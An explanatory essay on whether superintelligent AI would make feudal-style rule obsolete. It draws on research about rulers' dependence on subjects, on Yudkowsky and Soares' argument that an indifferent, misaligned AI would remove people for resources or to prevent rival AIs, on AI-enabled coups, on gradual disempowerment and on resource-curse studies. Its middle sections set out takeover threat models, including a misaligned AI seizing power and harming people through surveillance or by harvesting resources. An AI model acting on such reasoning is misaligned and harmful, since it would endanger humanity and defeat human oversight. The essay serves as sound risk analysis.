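# Why a superintelligence might make human political structures obsolete rather than produce new kings and serfs

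## What rulers have needed from the people they rule

Many people fear that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) will bring back something like feudalism, with a few owners, or the machines themselves, at the top and everyone else toiling beneath them. Others doubt the comparison. They argue that kings kept serfs because kings lived off them, whereas a ruler with capable enough AI would not have to live off anyone and might see no reason to keep subjects at all. Judging that argument requires knowing what rulers have got from their subjects and how much being useful protected those subjects.

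Rulers have depended on the people they rule for labour, revenue, and the soldiers and officials who carry out their orders. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that states serve their citizens largely as a by-product of this dependence. On this account, the state's need for willing workers, taxpayers and recruits may matter more than elections, which are the more visible mechanism.

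### A lord and his serfs

The simplest case is a medieval manor. A serf was a peasant whom law and custom tied to a lord's land. He worked the lord's fields for part of the week, paid dues in produce, and spent the rest of his time farming his own strips of land to feed his family. In return, the lord owed him protection and, by custom, support in a famine. The arrangement was harsh, but a lord who let his serfs starve had nobody to bring in the harvest. Even lords with a legal right to evict serfs rarely did so, because their labour was too valuable.

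Suppose a family on one plot grows ten sacks of grain a year and needs six to stay alive and fit for work. Those six sacks are the family's upkeep, meaning the land, energy and goods it takes to keep people alive. The lord can take the other four every year. If he takes seven, he gets more this year, but the plot will be empty by next spring. Economists and historians use the word extraction for a ruler taking labour, goods or money from people while keeping them alive and productive. The most a ruler can extract is what people produce beyond their upkeep.

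Now give the lord a machine that farms the same plot, brings in the same ten sacks and costs one sack a year to run. He keeps nine. If he goes on feeding the family it costs him six sacks a year, and he gets nothing back. He may still do it, out of affection or religion or fear of what the neighbours would think. What he has lost is the one reason that did not depend on his character. His alternative is removal, which means clearing people off land or resources, by expulsion or death, because the resources are worth more without them. (The sums change if he has spare land, or other work for the family to do, and some economists rest a good deal on that possibility.)

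The example also shows how little the old arrangement guaranteed. The serf got the six sacks he needed to survive, but the lord had no economic reason to give him a seventh, or freedom, or a vote. People got such things from rulers when they could withhold something the ruler wanted, and how well that worked depended on what they could withhold.

### Labour, revenue and enforcement

Workers can strike, run away or work badly. They also work better with schooling, so a state that competes with its neighbours has a reason to provide it. Kulveit and colleagues point to South Korea and Taiwan, where autocratic governments invested in education and the rule of law and democracy followed after about two generations. This evidence is only suggestive, because the Soviet Union schooled its people for longer and needed their work just as badly, yet held no free election until near its end. The scale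 of the dependence is harder to dispute. Wages and other payments for labour have made up about 60% of US national output for over a century.

An earlier account of the link between revenue and rights is *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime* (1985), in which the sociologist Charles Tilly compares the early European state to a protection racket. In Tilly's sequence, a great lord wins control of a territory by war. Further wars require men, arms, food and money, which the lord takes from the population. Collecting them creates tax offices, courts and police. Where ordinary people resisted vigorously, the authorities conceded guarantees of rights, representative institutions and courts of appeal. The sums were large, with British taxes rising from 15 to 24 percent of national income during the Napoleonic Wars.

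Tilly admitted that his essay offered "no evidence worthy of the name", but examples of the pattern are easy to find. ODI, a development think tank, lists the English parliament's gains over the Crown in 1688, the French king's summoning of the Estates General in 1789 and the American revolt against British taxes. In Spain, where the representative assembly withered, taxation froze. It is less clear whether the same bargain still operates. In *Does Taxation Lead to Representation?*, the political scientist Michael Ross (2004) tested the idea on 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found support for one version of it but not another.

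Governments still rely on taxing people who work. In the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, social security contributions brought in on average 25.5% of tax revenue in 2023 and personal income tax 23.7%, according to the OECD's *Revenue Statistics 2025* (2025). In all 29 countries that provided a breakdown, most of the income tax came from employment income. Taxes on consumption, which people pay mainly out of wages and pensions, made up 31%. Corporate income tax, which would fall most directly on the profits of an automated economy, made up 11.9%.

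Rulers have also needed the people who enforce their will. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, in *Of the First Principles of Government*, thought it surprising that the few govern the many so easily, given that force is always on the side of the governed. A sultan of Egypt might drive his harmless subjects "like brute beasts", but he had to lead his mamluks, the soldiers who kept him in power, "like men, by their opinion". Tilly notes that beyond the scale of a small city-state, no monarch could govern with his own armed force alone or pay enough staff to reach the ordinary citizen, so kings ruled through local magnates who were also potential rivals. Even rulers with absolute power on paper, such as Spain's early modern kings and the Ottoman sultans, had trouble collecting taxes. Ma and Rubin, in *Paradox of Power*, ask how an autocrat can motivate a tax collector who knows that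 the same autocrat might ruin him on a whim.

Every tyrant has needed guards, even if he needed little else from his subjects. Some rulers have come close to living on oil income alone, with no use for their subjects' labour or taxes. Political scientists call a state that lives mainly on such income a rentier state. But even these rulers depended on guards, who have families in the population and can refuse an order or stand aside while somebody else storms the palace.

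In *The Martial Origins of Democracy*, Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues (2018) found that conscription, the compulsory call-up of citizens, made governments more likely to extend the vote to more men, but only in wartime. The study covered 1,371 country-years since the Napoleonic Wars in which some men still lacked the vote, and it tested two explanations. If conscripts won the vote in return for risking their lives, the effect should appear during wars and concern men's suffrage in particular. If governments gave way because they feared armed men coming home, it should appear just after wars and come with wider democratic reforms. The results fit the first explanation better. Conscription had no detectable link to democratisation beyond the vote, or to votes for women, whom hardly any state drafted.

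This finding rests on only 47 extensions of the vote, so the conclusion is tentative. It suggests that states gave the vote to the people they needed, when they needed them, which is uncomfortable for anyone who hopes that usefulness protects people in general. But women also won the vote in many countries, so military usefulness cannot be the only thing that moves a government. Usefulness has also often failed to protect people. States have murdered whole groups of their own subjects while depending on the labour of the rest. Kulveit and colleagues accept this history, but reply that such regimes still relied on people and eventually collapsed if they could not meet basic human needs. That seems right, but this reliance limits what a ruler can do to a whole population and has never done much to protect a minority.

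### What an AI would have to be able to do

AI could free a ruler from these needs only if it could do the work people do. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is the usual name for AI that can do essentially all of that work at least as well as people can. Definitions vary. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) defines AGI by the ability to carry out any cognitive task a human can, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) defines it as a system roughly as intelligent as a single human. Expert surveys commonly use a third test, whether machines can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that much of the apparent disagreement about when AGI will arrive results from such differences in definition.

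The argument about subjects depends on the stricter definition, under which AI can do all the work, physical as well as mental. If an AI could do every desk job but couldn't dig a ditch or hold a street against a crowd, it would replace a ruler's tax inspectors, but the ruler would still need farmhands and soldiers, at least until someone built the robots.

A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than the best humans, and than human organisations, at nearly everything. The comparison with organisations matters because a ministry or a large company can already do things no single person could. A ruler whose AI outperformed individuals but not institutions would still need people to staff the institutions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition includes social skills and general wisdom as well as scientific creativity. Much of ruling is persuasion, so a machine that excelled only at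 mathematics and engineering could not do a good part of the job.

By late 2026 a ruler who needs no one was still hypothetical, but AI had made the idea more than pure fantasy. *From AGI to ASI*, published that June, describes current models as already superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough to count as AGI. On that account, the first AGI will be superhuman at many tasks from the day it exists. But nobody had a system that could replace an entire workforce, and governments still collected taxes from wage earners and gave orders to human officials.

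An AI's capability does not determine what it would use its abilities for. A misaligned AI has goals that differ from those its makers intended. An indifferent superintelligence gives no weight, positive or negative, to human welfare. Misalignment and indifference often occur together, but either can occur alone. If engineers set out to build an AI that makes people happy, and it keeps them permanently sedated, it is misaligned but not indifferent. An AI that a firm built solely to maximise output might be indifferent to human welfare while having exactly the goal the firm intended.

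### Who would be ruling

A ruler is whoever holds decisive power over a population, whether a person, a group or an AI system. Discussions of AI and serfdom often conflate two different situations.

In one scenario, an AI rules for its own ends. How it treats people then depends on what its goals require and whether people are part of them. Nobody can assume that it would be vain or lonely, or that it would want courtiers.

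In the other case, humans rule through AI that obeys them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes how a dictator might build an automated army and police force that follows orders with total loyalty and puts down any uprising. Such a ruler would not have to fear a revolt by his own soldiers, as sultans did with their mamluks. The essay *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* argues that AI makes capital, such as data centres and the software they run, an increasingly general substitute for labour, so its owners have less need to pay people for their time. These rulers would still be human, however, with relatives, reputations and perhaps a conscience. Some might also keep other people around because they enjoy having someone to look down on.

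One situation could lead to the other. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a person who seizes power with AI must trust the AI to carry out the seizure and cannot easily use other humans to keep it in check, so a misaligned system could very easily take power for itself. Neither situation requires a coup. Kulveit and colleagues use the term gradual disempowerment for a slow loss of human influence as AI replaces people in the economy, culture and the state. A government that comes to depend on taxes from AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens, even if it still holds regular elections.

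### What could happen to people nobody needs

Serfdom is one fate for the powerless, and it presupposes that the powerful want their work. Without that, several others come into view.

A ruler might displace people, and could do so without soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues describe a wealthy economy in which AI systems outbid humans for land, energy and raw materials until ordinary people cannot afford necessities. A ruler might also break people down for resources, since human bodies, and the fields and cities that sustain them, consist of matter and energy that an AI could use for something else. This possibility applies mostly to an AI ruling for its own ends, because it is hard to picture a human tyrant wanting it. Or the ruler might ignore people and take what it wants from uninhabited places. How long that lasts would depend on how much the ruler later wants.

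Finally, a ruler might provide for people out of concern for them. The essay *When The Future Doesn't Need Us* imagines humans who survive without any control over the future as "something like pets". With human owners in charge, concern could take the form of welfare payments or charity, and *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World Than The End Of Capitalism* raises the possibility of a world so rich that even a tiny amount of redistribution would let the poor live like kings. These people might eat far better than any serf did, but a lord needed his serfs' labor at every harvest, however he felt about them. People whom a ruler supports only out of concern would have to rely on that concern and on whatever laws or promises it has left in place.

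Parliaments, courts and schools grew up partly because rulers needed something from the people they ruled. If a ruler needs nothing from people, what happens to them and to these institutions? The premise may be false, since even a very capable AI might leave some human work worth paying for. Even if it is true, the outcome might be gentler than removal, because property law holds, because somebody cares, or because a secure ruler does best when his subjects prosper, as the economist Mancur Olson's theory of the taxing ruler implies. The bleakest answer starts from an AI that is indifferent to people.

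## The argument that an indifferent superintelligence would have no use for subjects

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the strongest form of that answer. It considers the ways people might stay useful to a superintelligence and rejects each of them. As quoted in a review by the physician Mark Huntington (2026), the book argues that people would make poor trading partners and poor pets, and that the AI would neither need them nor leave them alone.

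As a set of premises, the argument runs like this:

1. The AI has goals that it can achieve more fully with more resources, and human welfare is not among them.
2. It can build machines that do anything people could do for it, at a lower cost in resources.
3. People, and the things that keep them alive, take up matter, energy and land that the AI could put to use.
4. People who have built one superintelligence could build another, which might compete with it.

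If machines do every job more cheaply, the AI has no reason to keep serfs. It might still ignore people, as most of us ignore the ants in a field, but the claims about resources and rivals are meant to rule that out. An AI strong enough to remove people would therefore serve its goals better by doing so than by employing them or leaving them alone.

The argument assumes that the AI would win any struggle with humanity. A Lawfare review of the book lists whether it would win as one of three questions that Yudkowsky and Soares leave open, along with how hard it is to align an AI and what will happen before the first superhuman one exists. The assumption is fair here because the question is what a superintelligence would do with people once it ruled them.

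One reason to expect indifference is that nobody chooses the goals an AI ends up with. Training adjusts billions of numbers inside it until its outputs score well. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) explains the worry with a comparison from the book. Prehistoric people who sought out energy-rich food were more likely to survive, so their descendants like sweet things. Those descendants then invented sucralose, which is sweet but contains no energy. Similarly, once an AI trained to please people had more power, it might pursue something connected to pleasing them only through its training. The book calls an AI's mature preferences "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own".

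This step is probably the most disputed, because today's chatbots mostly do help the people who use them. In Clearer Thinking's podcast interview *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), Soares replies that we can't tell from good behaviour in training whether an AI cares about people or has odd drives that happen to overlap with caring, since both kinds would behave well. He relies instead on cases of bad behaviour, such as chatbots that encourage a user's delusions even though they can explain, when asked, why they shouldn't. Those cases show that training does not produce exactly what engineers want, but they are weaker evidence that it produces no concern for people at all.

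### From a line about atoms to a book

The best-known statement of the idea comes from Yudkowsky's chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), which had circulated as a draft since 2006. He wrote that the AI neither hates nor loves you, but "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else".

In the chapter, the line follows a story in which an AI works out how to design proteins, uses them to build molecular machines, and within about a week can rearrange matter on a large scale. People have lost by the time they decide to act. Yudkowsky added that such an AI would not need robot armies, blackmail or economic pressure. Rulers use those to make people do things, but this AI can do everything it wants by itself.

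In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares (2023) explained why an AI that is truly indifferent to people and other sentient life would kill us. He thought it would have more than one sufficient reason. It could use the energy in living things, it could use the sun, and it would have a reason to stop people from building a competitor. He left the case for expecting indifference to other writings.

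By 2025 the argument no longer depended on an AI that improves itself in a runaway loop. Soares told Clearer Thinking that such a loop was plausible but "not central at all", since an AI smarter and faster than people could reshape the world without one. The book's fifth chapter and online resources give more space to whether people could be useful, and argue that people are hardly ever the most efficient solution to a problem.

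### Why it would not keep slaves

A slave costs his owner food, a place to sleep and somebody to watch him. A machine needs power and repairs, but it doesn't run away or plot against its owner. In the example of the manor, the family used up six sacks of grain where the machine used one, and that was before the lord had paid any guards. An AI that is good enough at rearranging matter, Soares argues, could take a person apart and build a better trading partner out of the pieces, or "a drone that doesn't even ask for payment". (Economists reply that it can pay to trade even with a partner who is worse at everything, though people would still have to earn enough to cover their upkeep.)

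In the film *The Matrix*, machines keep people in pods as a source of heat and electricity. In *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, a supplement to the book, Yudkowsky and Soares treat this as a typical mistake, because there are better ways to generate both. A human body gives off no more energy than it takes in as food, so the machines would do better to burn the food.

An AI could value something that people happen to produce, such as art or truth, and still have no reason to keep people as they are. The same supplement illustrates this with an AI that values symmetry. People have symmetrical bodies and make many car wheels, but the AI could turn the same atoms into objects more symmetrical than any person. Even if its notion of symmetry ranked people very highly, it would get more of what it valued by cloning the most symmetrical person alive and storing the copies with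 as few resources as possible.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with how people treat hens. People keep hens because they have no cheaper way to make eggs, and they keep them in whatever conditions produce the most eggs for the money. People have also bred some chickens to grow breasts so large that the birds cannot walk. A serf was better off because his lord needed a peasant's ordinary skills, whereas a breeder can change the animal to suit the product.

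People might also hope to serve as advisers because they see things differently from a machine. In *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI could design artificial minds that are more varied than any group of people and need fewer resources to run. They add that a person working with an AI plays chess worse than the AI alone, and that doctors who combine their own knowledge with an AI's often diagnose patients less accurately than the AI does. Both are narrow tasks with checkable answers. They show that human help can make a result worse, but not that it always would.

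The comparison with farm animals also suggests a period in which something like serfdom could exist. Soares notes that cows survive partly because people cannot yet turn the same matter into anything more useful to them. By that reasoning, an AI that could not yet build good robots would want human miners and electricians to keep working, perhaps in serf-like conditions. It would also have a motive to replace them quickly. Dineen (2026), a student summarising the book's fifth chapter, reports its argument that people who run an AI's power supply can switch it off, so the AI would prefer an automated supply.

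### How people would die or lose their place

Once the AI can replace people, they die "as a side effect", as Soares put it to Clearer Thinking, like ants under a skyscraper. The same process could displace people before it killed them. Most people wish orangutans well, as AI Frontiers notes in its summary, but they still destroy the animals' habitat because they want the land. An AI that covered the plains with solar panels and factories could push people onto whatever land it had not yet reached.

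Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who commented on Soares's post, thinks the by-products of rapid industry are more likely to kill people than any project in space. The simplest by-product is heat. Nearly all the energy a machine uses ends up as heat, and the planet has to warm up to radiate the extra heat away. Humanity uses roughly 20 terawatts, while the Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. If machines on the ground gave off a tenth as much heat as the sun supplies, the planet would warm by about 6°C, ignoring knock-on effects. An economy starting from today's level would reach that point in a little over nine doublings. After fewer than thirteen doublings, its machines would give off as much heat as the sun supplies, and the planet would warm by nearly 50°C. The Listener, a New Zealand magazine, mentions a more extreme scenario from the book, in which a superintelligence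 boils the oceans dry by using them as coolant.

The AI might also harvest plants and animals directly for the energy they store. Soares suggests that an AI could burn them to carry out its plans sooner. Christiano accepts that this would work but says the time gained would be negligible compared with the time an AI would save by letting its industry wreck the climate.

A superintelligence could kill people without attacking them if it built a Dyson sphere, a hypothetical shell or swarm of collectors around the sun that captures nearly all of its energy. If it kept that energy for its own use, the Earth would go dark and the biosphere would freeze. The energy available in space includes the sunlight that people live on, which answers the common suggestion that a superintelligence would find so much more energy there that it would have no reason to bother with the Earth.

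The last route is the only one in which the AI deliberately targets people. Soares writes that humanity might be no match for a superintelligence, but another superintelligence built by humans could be. The AI could watch everybody and shut down each attempt to build one, but people would keep trying to evade surveillance, and he thinks killing them would be much easier. "Why leave clever antagonists at your rear?" he asks. Kings also worried about rebellious peasants, but they needed the peasants' work.

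### States, taxes, laws and classes

None of these routes involves governing anybody. People have almost complete power over orangutans, but nobody taxes an orangutan or writes laws for it to obey. A superintelligence of this kind would have the same power over people but would do hardly any of the things human rulers do.

An AI with its own power stations and factories would gain nothing from taxing human wages, so it would have no reason to count people, assess their incomes or keep them in work. The bargaining over taxes that Charles Tilly traced in Europe would never start. Refusing to work would give people no leverage either, because the machines would run without them.

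Human governments might carry on for a while, holding elections and taxing their own citizens to pay for schools and pensions until the construction reached them. But they could not defend their territory, and a government that cannot stop a superintelligence from building a power station on its farmland has lost most of what makes it a state.

The AIs might have laws of their own. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, Yudkowsky and Soares say it is hard to tell whether one AI would dominate or several would share power. A single AI would have nobody to make laws with. Several might agree to respect each other's property, and might be able to check one another's honesty by inspecting each other's workings, which people could not do. Nothing in such an agreement would require them to recognise human property, just as people who respect each other's property don't consider it theft when a farmer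 takes a hen's eggs.

They also imagine a city whose founding laws give most of the property and all the big decisions to mice, which vote by running across a board marked with the options. Nobody could say when the people of that city would take over, but it would be odd to expect the mice to stay in charge. The comparison is weaker than it looks because humans, unlike the mice, would have written the first laws that AIs lived under and tried to train the AIs to obey them. It works best against the view that the laws would hold even if the training had failed.

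Classes would lose their meaning too. A landlord differs from his tenant because he owns what the tenant needs, and that difference disappears when both are losing the same land to an AI that recognises neither the deed nor the lease. People who fear a permanent underclass, a class with no work, no capital and no way up, assume there will be an upper class above it. On this account there would be no human upper class for long, and the AI would not be living off anybody.

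### What follows from indifference alone

An indifferent AI lacks one reason to spare people, but it would have a reason to get rid of them only if they stood in the way of one of its goals.

An AI whose only goal was to keep one city's trains on time could manage with a few power stations and would have no use for the sun. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AIs to seek more resources than that. Soares told Clearer Thinking that more sunlight and more computers would help with almost any drive. He thinks training leaves an AI with a tangle of drives, and only one would have to be open-ended for the AI to keep seeking more. Even the railway AI might have a use for spare power stations in case some failed. Their view is plausible, but it is a prediction about what training will produce. An AI could also give no weight to human welfare without being ambitious.

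If the AI does have an open-ended goal, complete indifference becomes very dangerous. Soares points out that such an AI would not have to choose between the biosphere and the sun, because it could harvest both. Harvesting the biosphere would be worthwhile if it yielded any more energy than it took. But that gain might be very small, so even a slight preference for keeping people alive could outweigh it. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* similarly compares what the AI would give up by keeping people alive through an industrial expansion with the strength of its motive to do so.

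The outcome also depends on how much the AI would want to build. The Earth would lose its sunlight only if the AI built on the scale of the solar system, not if it confined itself to a few deserts.

Death by overheating depends more on the AI being in a hurry. An AI that wasn't could limit its industry on Earth and do the rest of its building in space. Christiano estimates that keeping the Earth habitable would delay an AI by something closer to a month than a year. Soares argues that even a short delay might matter, because the universe is expanding and distant galaxies are moving permanently out of reach. That would matter only to an AI whose goals extended to other galaxies.

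Competition would give less ambitious AIs a reason to hurry. If several were fighting for control, a lead of a few days could win one of them a much larger share of everything, and Christiano considers this the most likely way for humanity to die after an AI takeover. Soares does not expect long fights, because he thinks a single AI could quickly gain a decisive advantage. If he is right, the winner would be under less pressure, and any reason to hurry would have to come from the receding galaxies.

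The worry about a rival AI doesn't depend on indifference, since an AI that was fond of people might also want to stop them from building a competitor. It also doesn't clearly lead to killing, because taking away the chip factories and data centres might be enough. Carl Shulman, a researcher who also commented on the post, argued that an advanced AI society could assign several superintelligent police to every human being at a cost that was not large compared with feeding that person. That seems right for a superintelligence with robots everywhere. For a weaker AI that had just taken over, Christiano thinks killing most people might be the easiest way to win. The two pressures conflict at that stage, because an AI with few robots has the most to fear from people and also the most need of them as workers.

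### Caplan's early objection

The economist Bryan Caplan accepted much of this argument in March 2016 but was still not worried. Yudkowsky had listed four statements and asked which Caplan denied, and Caplan went through them on his blog.

He agreed that AIs are not automatically nice. He also fully agreed that an AI built to make paperclips could harm people without hating them, because leaving anyone alive would mean making fewer paperclips. But he rejected the claim that AIs might gain ability very fast or far surpass people. He thought another economist, Robin Hanson, had won a debate with Yudkowsky about this, and said he would be grateful if self-driving cars arrived before his younger son was old enough to drive, which was ten years away.

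Yudkowsky replied in the comments that timing is the hardest thing about AI to forecast, and that he seemed to be planning for 8 to 40 years. But he said he would be "pretty shocked" if an AI could pass for human in an hour of unrestricted questioning and ordinary life was still going on two years later. He would be surprised to see such an AI at all before the end of the world.

AI has progressed faster than Caplan expected and, so far, less abruptly than Yudkowsky expected. Driverless taxis were carrying paying passengers in several American cities before Caplan's ten years were up. Chatbots can now talk for an hour on almost any subject, although a determined examiner could probably still tell they are machines, and ordinary life goes on.

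Slower progress would give people time to notice trouble and might keep any single AI from getting far enough ahead to act unopposed. It would not change what an indifferent AI, or a group of them, would have reason to do once strong enough. Caplan had already conceded the point about paperclips, and one commenter told him that this concession made dangerous AIs sound easy to build by accident.

Caplan found it plausible that some AIs would be dangerous, but only because governments would deliberately make them so, and he thought this no more frightening than the nasty governments that already existed. But those governments have always needed taxpayers and soldiers, and an AI that obeyed them could do the work of both.

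## The argument that human owners of AI would stop needing the population

Suppose instead that AI stays obedient and its owners rule. They would have a workforce that draws no wages, and they might have as little use for everyone else as the lord with his machine had for the family on the plot. The essayists Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) that governments and companies in this position would lose their incentive to invest in people. The name comes from the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and govern themselves worse than other countries. The comparison is useful because political scientists have spent decades studying governments that live on money their people did not earn for them.

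### From income without workers to the end of schooling

Drago and Laine argue that powerful organisations look after people because people bring in money, as taxpayers or employees, and can affect who stays in power, by voting or threatening revolt. In their view, governments provide schools, roads, courts that protect property, and a safety net that lets people risk starting a business because they hope to collect more tax. Companies behave similarly. Silicon Valley firms have done their programmers' laundry, which earned the firms nothing directly but might have stopped a programmer from leaving.

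Drago and Laine imagine AI first replacing junior staff in large office-based companies. In their scenario, a system in 2030 does a junior employee's work better and faster for $10,000 a year, a saving of at least 80%. Most firms start by hiring fewer graduates. As the systems improve, firms use a bad quarter as an excuse to lay off the juniors, then the managers and in some cases the executives. A firm that kept its staff out of kindness would lose business to firms that didn't. Drago and Laine expect regulation, unions and scepticism to slow this down, and they admit that a company with no human staff is their most speculative stage. They also expect robots to lag behind software, so manual workers would keep earning for longer.

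The income then goes to whoever owns what production still needs, such as AI systems, chips, robots, land and energy. Governments would get most of their revenue from taxing these owners. According to *The Intelligence Curse*, one sign of this would be a rich, diversified country whose government revenue began to look like that of a major oil producer. Norway gets about 30% of its revenue from oil and Saudi Arabia about 75%, far more than most rich countries get from taxing companies.

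A government that wanted to go on living off wages could not do so for long. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, set out a formula from the economists Korinek and Lockwood for the most that taxes on labour can raise, as a share of national income:

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital, and ε measures how strongly taxable work shrinks when the tax on it rises. If ε is 0.5, for illustration, and workers earn 60% of national income, roughly the American figure, the ceiling is 46%. If their share fell to 10%, the ceiling would be a little under 10%, whatever rate the government set.

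The next step is the end of investment in people. Suppose a government spends $150,000 on a child's education, which raises her lifetime earnings by $900,000, and takes a third of that gain, $300,000, in tax. If AI cuts the gain in earnings to $300,000, the government gets back only $100,000 and loses $50,000, even though she has a job and earns more than she would have without school. The financial case for schooling therefore fails well before people stop working. It could fail sooner if people expect the change. Kulveit and colleagues point out that neither firms nor students have much reason to pay for skills that they expect machines to have soon.

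Some jobs might survive because people want a human to do them. Most parents, for instance, would rather have a human teacher for their children. Drago and Laine reply that even if parents still wanted human teachers, the state would have no incentive to fund schools, and parents without wages could not pay for them.

A more common objection is that companies need customers, so impoverishing everybody would hurt them. But owners can sell to one another. One might want to colonise Mars and another to excavate the ocean floor, and all of them would want energy, robots and security. In such an economy, a café chain would close while its landlord did better than ever. The objection seems right only in that businesses that depend on ordinary people's spending would resist their impoverishment, but those businesses would also be losing money and influence.

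On this account, people who cannot earn enough to live on would depend on the charity of the powerful, and might not receive it. Competition makes the charity harder to sustain, because a state that taxed its AI companies to give everyone an income might fall behind one that did not. Drago and Laine do not think this is inevitable. They want developers to build AI that makes workers more useful, and ordinary people to own and control some of it.

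The argument is based on the idea that public spending is mostly an investment, but a lot of it isn't. Governments already spend heavily on pensioners and on people too ill to work, who will never pay the money back. Pensioners get this money partly because they vote. So the outcome depends a good deal on people's power over who governs, which is the other reason to look after them, and on whether they would keep that power once their work was no longer needed.

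### What stands behind a vote

A government that loses an election usually leaves office. If it tried to stay, officials might stop carrying out its orders, taxpayers might stop paying, and soldiers might refuse to clear the streets. Kulveit and colleagues examine how AI would affect a government's reliance on each of these groups.

They agree with Drago and Laine about revenue but worry more about force, because a government with automated weapons would depend less on soldiers and police who can refuse orders. Surveillance systems might also predict unrest and shut it down before a protest could put pressure on anyone. Governments also depend on people for administration, and this dependence is perhaps the easiest to lose. Tax collection works because most people pay without being forced, and human officials use judgement when they apply rules. AI systems that drafted laws and helped to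 judge cases could make the law so complicated that a citizen would need another AI to use it.

This could happen without a tyrant, because a country that kept its human soldiers and clerks might fall behind a rival that replaced them. AI clerks would be cheap and would not take bribes or build factions. Kulveit and colleagues think public services could well improve, with less crime and petty corruption, which would make it harder for people to notice what they were losing.

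They distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people remain comfortable, possibly richer than now, and still vote, but ministers rely on AI systems for advice on which laws to pass and how to write them, and a government can withdraw rights with few consequences. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to keep basic freedoms or even to afford necessities.

Kulveit and colleagues warn that the obvious remedy, taxing AI and sharing out the proceeds, would reverse the old dependence between state and citizens. A government that relies on its citizens' taxes needs their cooperation, which gives them economic leverage over it. If they lived on government payments instead, they would lose that leverage and the state would gain leverage over them, even if the payments were generous.

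The two accounts differ over who ends up in charge. Drago and Laine expect it to be the human owners, at least for a while. Kulveit and colleagues think a great deal of power could pass to AI systems, in which case the owners might lose power too.

In both accounts, people can see their leverage shrinking before it is gone. Voters could use that time, while governments still need them, to write protections into law or claim a share in the ownership of AI. A slow transition would help, but only if voters agreed on what was happening. Comparing oil-producing countries gives some idea of how much it helps to have protections in place beforehand, because a few were settled democracies before they found oil and most were not.

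### What oil money has done to governments

Political scientists had long suspected that oil hinders democracy, mainly because the oil states of the Middle East were rich and undemocratic. This was hard to test within the region, since nearly every government there was authoritarian, with or without oil. Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, tested it on 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He measured oil reliance by the value of fuel exports relative to GDP and scored each government for democracy from 0 to 10. He then compared countries while controlling for income, the size of the Muslim population, membership of the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) and how democratic each country had been five years earlier.

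Countries that relied more on oil were less democratic. Reliance as heavy as that of Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait in 1995 was associated with a score about 1.5 points lower on the scale. Other minerals had a similar effect, but exports of food and other crops did not. That fits the theory, because farming employs many people and most of the money from it goes to private growers. Ross also found that states that raised more of their revenue from personal and corporate taxes were more democratic. Adding taxes to the analysis shrank the effect of oil by 17%, so lighter taxation may explain part of that effect, though apparently not most of it.

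The damage was greater in poor countries. In Ross's model, a country of 20 million people with an average income of $800 a year loses 0.93 points over five years if it begins to export $10 billion of oil a year. With an average income of $8,000, it loses 0.16 points. Ross noted that large oil finds had no discernible effect on democracy in Norway, Britain or the United States. This is mildly encouraging for the United States, where much of the AI industry is based.

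Ross reported in a footnote that the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant when he compared each country only with its own past, which removed every lasting difference between countries. Perhaps something that predated the oil, rather than the oil itself, made Saudi Arabia authoritarian.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo pressed this point in 2011. Using data going back to 1800, they compared each country with itself over time, allowing for worldwide changes from year to year. They found no evidence of a resource curse. They judged that at most eight of 53 countries that relied on resources might have been cursed, while the rest had become more democratic or seemed unaffected.

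Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reran the analysis on the same data but allowed the effect of oil to change around 1980. They found no strong evidence of a curse before then either, but afterwards oil clearly held democracy back. Between 1940 and 1980, dictatorships with and without significant oil became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, those without it did so more than twice as often if "significant" means at least $100 of oil per person a year, and five times as often if it means at least $500. Andersen and Ross also objected to the count of 53 countries, because most oil states did become somewhat more democratic, but countries without oil democratized much more over the same years.

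Their explanation for the date matters for AI because it depends on who collected the profits. Until the 1970s, a handful of foreign companies kept most of the profit from oil in developing countries, so the oil did little to free rulers from depending on their subjects. Governments then nationalised the industry or forced better contracts on the companies, and the money began to reach rulers directly.

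Ross was defending his own earlier finding, so an outside check is useful. Many countries have gaps in their records, and studies that drop those countries can mislead. The political scientist Ranjit Lall filled the gaps with statistical estimates and reran the analysis. His results supported Andersen and Ross over Haber and Menaldo. Ross (2013) reviewed the field in *The Politics of the Resource Curse* and concluded that there was robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian governments last longer. This is a narrower claim than saying that petroleum destroys democracies.

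Smith and Waldner dispute even the narrower claim in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*. They think any curse is overwhelmingly confined to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. Since the early 1980s, oil producers in Latin America have become democratic, as has Indonesia, while African producers have mixed records. The two also suspect that the small Gulf states distort the statistics. Several tiny monarchies survived as independent countries because they had oil and a foreign protector, while similar places without oil were absorbed by larger neighbours and so don't appear in the data as monarchies. When Smith and Waldner correct for this, they find no evidence of a curse, and they think oil may even have helped stabilise some new democracies.

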